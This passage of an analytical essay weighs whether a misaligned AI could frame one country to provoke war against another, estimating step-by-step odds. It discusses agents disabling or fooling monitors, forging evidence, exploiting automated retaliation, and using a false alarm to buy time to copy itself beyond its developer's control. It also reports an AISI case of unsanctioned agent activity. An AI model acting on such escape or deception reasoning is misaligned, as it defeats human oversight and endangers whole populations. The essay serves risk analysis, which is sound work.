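An AI needs no accomplices for a purely digital attack, which would help it stay hidden, but it has to run on somebody's computers, where it could be monitored. While it runs on its developer's machines, the developer may be able to read its reasoning. METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, which made monitoring that reasoning likely to work. Real monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and agents could disable or fool some of them. An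 AI planning a false flag would therefore face the greatest risk of discovery before it attacked. If it escaped to computers that nobody monitored, investigators would lose this advantage.

AI would help an attacker most in making the evidence point to a chosen party. It can produce fluent text, fake recordings and imitation malware more cheaply than a person can. The evidence for this is good for individual clues but much weaker for a complete false trail. An outside attacker still can't change other people's records, and a single contradiction may expose it. One agent in the AISI runs failed to fool a student for a few days, and none of the agents faced the harder task of deceiving professional investigators for months.

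It is less clear that AI would make victims more likely to believe the evidence. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. But ordering an attack because of a fake is a much bigger step than believing one online, and leaders who know that anyone can fake a video may also become more sceptical of real ones. A government considering war can still check the story with its allies and with the accused. An outside attacker will probably still gain more from existing hatred than from better fakes.

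Getting the victim to strike looks like the hardest step, because political leaders would still have to make that decision, even with AI. AI Frontiers argues that no leader would hand a decision about nuclear war to a machine. It cites American law, which calls for keeping a human involved, and a 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons. In a King's College London study, language models chose nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises, but AI Frontiers considers this a poor guide to what governments would do.

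That argument is convincing about nuclear launches, but a conventional strike or a cyberattack in response would need less thought, and Erskine and Miller expect that governments may automate some forms of self-defence. If an AI attacker could trigger an automated response, the victim might hit the framed party before any leader had considered the evidence. Governments can prevent this by requiring a person to approve any response that would hit another country.

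An AI attacker may not need to do much to keep the truth from emerging until after the victim has retaliated. Governments have sometimes struck within days, as they did after the Gulf of Tonkin reports and the Argov shooting, and no investigation is reliably that fast. AI Frontiers predicts that the time available for a nuclear decision will shrink from 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten as countries deploy weapons that can manoeuvre around sensors. The attacker loses this advantage if the victim is willing to wait.

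AI would help an attacker most with forging evidence, which has seldom determined whether a war began, and least with persuading a government that doesn't want to fight.

### Five steps and twenty attempts

Suppose each of the five steps has a 50 percent chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The whole plan then works only 3 percent of the time (0.5^5 ≈ 0.031). An attacker that makes many attempts has much better odds. With twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

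1 − (1 − 0.5^5)^20 ≈ 47%.

These percentages are invented, and the answer changes greatly if they do.

| Chance of each step | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 5% |
| 50% | 3% | 47% |
| 70% | 17% | 97% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to reality, and reality might be worse for the attacker than any of them. The table mainly shows that a small change in the difficulty of each step matters a lot, and that an attacker doesn't need a good plan if failure would do it little harm.

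The steps also tend to succeed or fail together. A government that badly wants a war is more likely to believe false evidence, to strike, and to strike before anyone can correct the mistake. Suppose that each of those three steps has a 90 percent chance of success in half of all crises and a 10 percent chance in the other half. Each step still has an average chance of 50 percent, but the chance that all three succeed rises from 12.5 to 36.5 percent. With the first two steps still at 50 percent each, the whole plan works about 9 percent of the time instead of 3. An attacker that could recognise the more dangerous crises and act only in those would succeed 18 percent of the time.

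Other connections between the steps work against the attacker. Every false clue gives investigators more to examine, so a trail that points more clearly to the framed party may also make the attacker easier to find. A slow, careful victim is likely to hinder the plan at several steps, because it questions the evidence and delays the strike, which leaves more time to discover the truth.

The attempts aren't independent either. If the same model plans all of them, they may share a weakness, such as a habit that investigators learn to recognise. In the extreme case, all twenty succeed or fail together, and the chance of success is the same 3 percent as for a single attempt. The attacker would also have to try the same governments repeatedly, because few pairs of countries are hostile and powerful enough for a war between them to protect it.

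Repeated attempts could make those governments more suspicious of each other, much as a real attack in the Gulf of Tonkin made a false report of a second one easier to believe. But the attempts could also undermine one another, as the conflicting clues in Olympic Destroyer did. A government that had exposed one false flag would also examine the next more carefully.

Failure also harms the attacker if it reveals who is responsible. Suppose that each attempt has a 3 percent chance of starting a war and a 10 percent chance of exposing the AI attacker, and that exposure ends the campaign. Without the risk of exposure, twenty attempts made one after another would have about a 46 percent chance of starting a war. With it, that chance falls to about 22 percent, and the attacker has a 72 percent chance of being exposed before it starts one. Making many attempts is therefore a poor strategy for an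 attacker that mainly wants to avoid backlash, unless almost none of the failures can be traced to it.

An attacker that doesn't care whether it survives could launch all twenty attempts at once, before exposure stopped any of them. That is more dangerous for the countries involved, but such an attacker wouldn't need to avoid the backlash.

### Delaying the response and escaping it

A successful false flag delays the response to the true attacker, but the attacker escapes only if no response ever comes. The officers who staged the Mukden incident kept up their cover story until after Japan's defeat, long after the plot had given them Manchuria. The Russian officers charged over Olympic Destroyer have avoided trial by staying in Russia, even though their false clues failed long ago.

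An AI attacker has no country. A delay would let it escape only if it used the time to reach somewhere governments couldn't shut down, or to become too powerful for them to defeat. How much a delay would help depends on what the AI could do in that time.

The usual reason for thinking that an AI would benefit from waiting is that it would grow stronger. Goldstein notes that AI systems may become more capable with more data and computing power, perhaps suddenly. If an attacker's strength doubled every T months, a delay of d months would multiply it by 2^(d/T). With an invented doubling time of six months, the attacker would become about 11 percent stronger in the 27 days that Kaspersky took to present its evidence of the Olympic forgery, and about forty times stronger in the 32 months before the American charges.

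This calculation overstates the attacker's prospects, because governments and companies would also have better AI after 32 months. The attacker would need to grow faster than they do, and a hidden system on stolen or rented computers could easily grow more slowly than the largest AI companies. A war would also make it harder to get new chips.

A short delay could still be enough for a single task. An AI that needed two days to copy itself to computers outside its developer's control would gain a lot if a plausible false alarm kept the developer looking for foreign hackers during that time. This deception is much more realistic than a catalytic war, because it only has to mislead a few people briefly and doesn't require any government to use force.

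But companies and governments can sometimes act before they know who is guilty. When AISI discovered the unsanctioned activity in July, it stopped all the runs and disabled internal access to its most capable models before it had worked out what each agent had done. If governments similarly restricted powerful AI systems while they investigated a suspicious attack, an AI attacker could suffer some of the backlash even if everyone still blamed the framed party.
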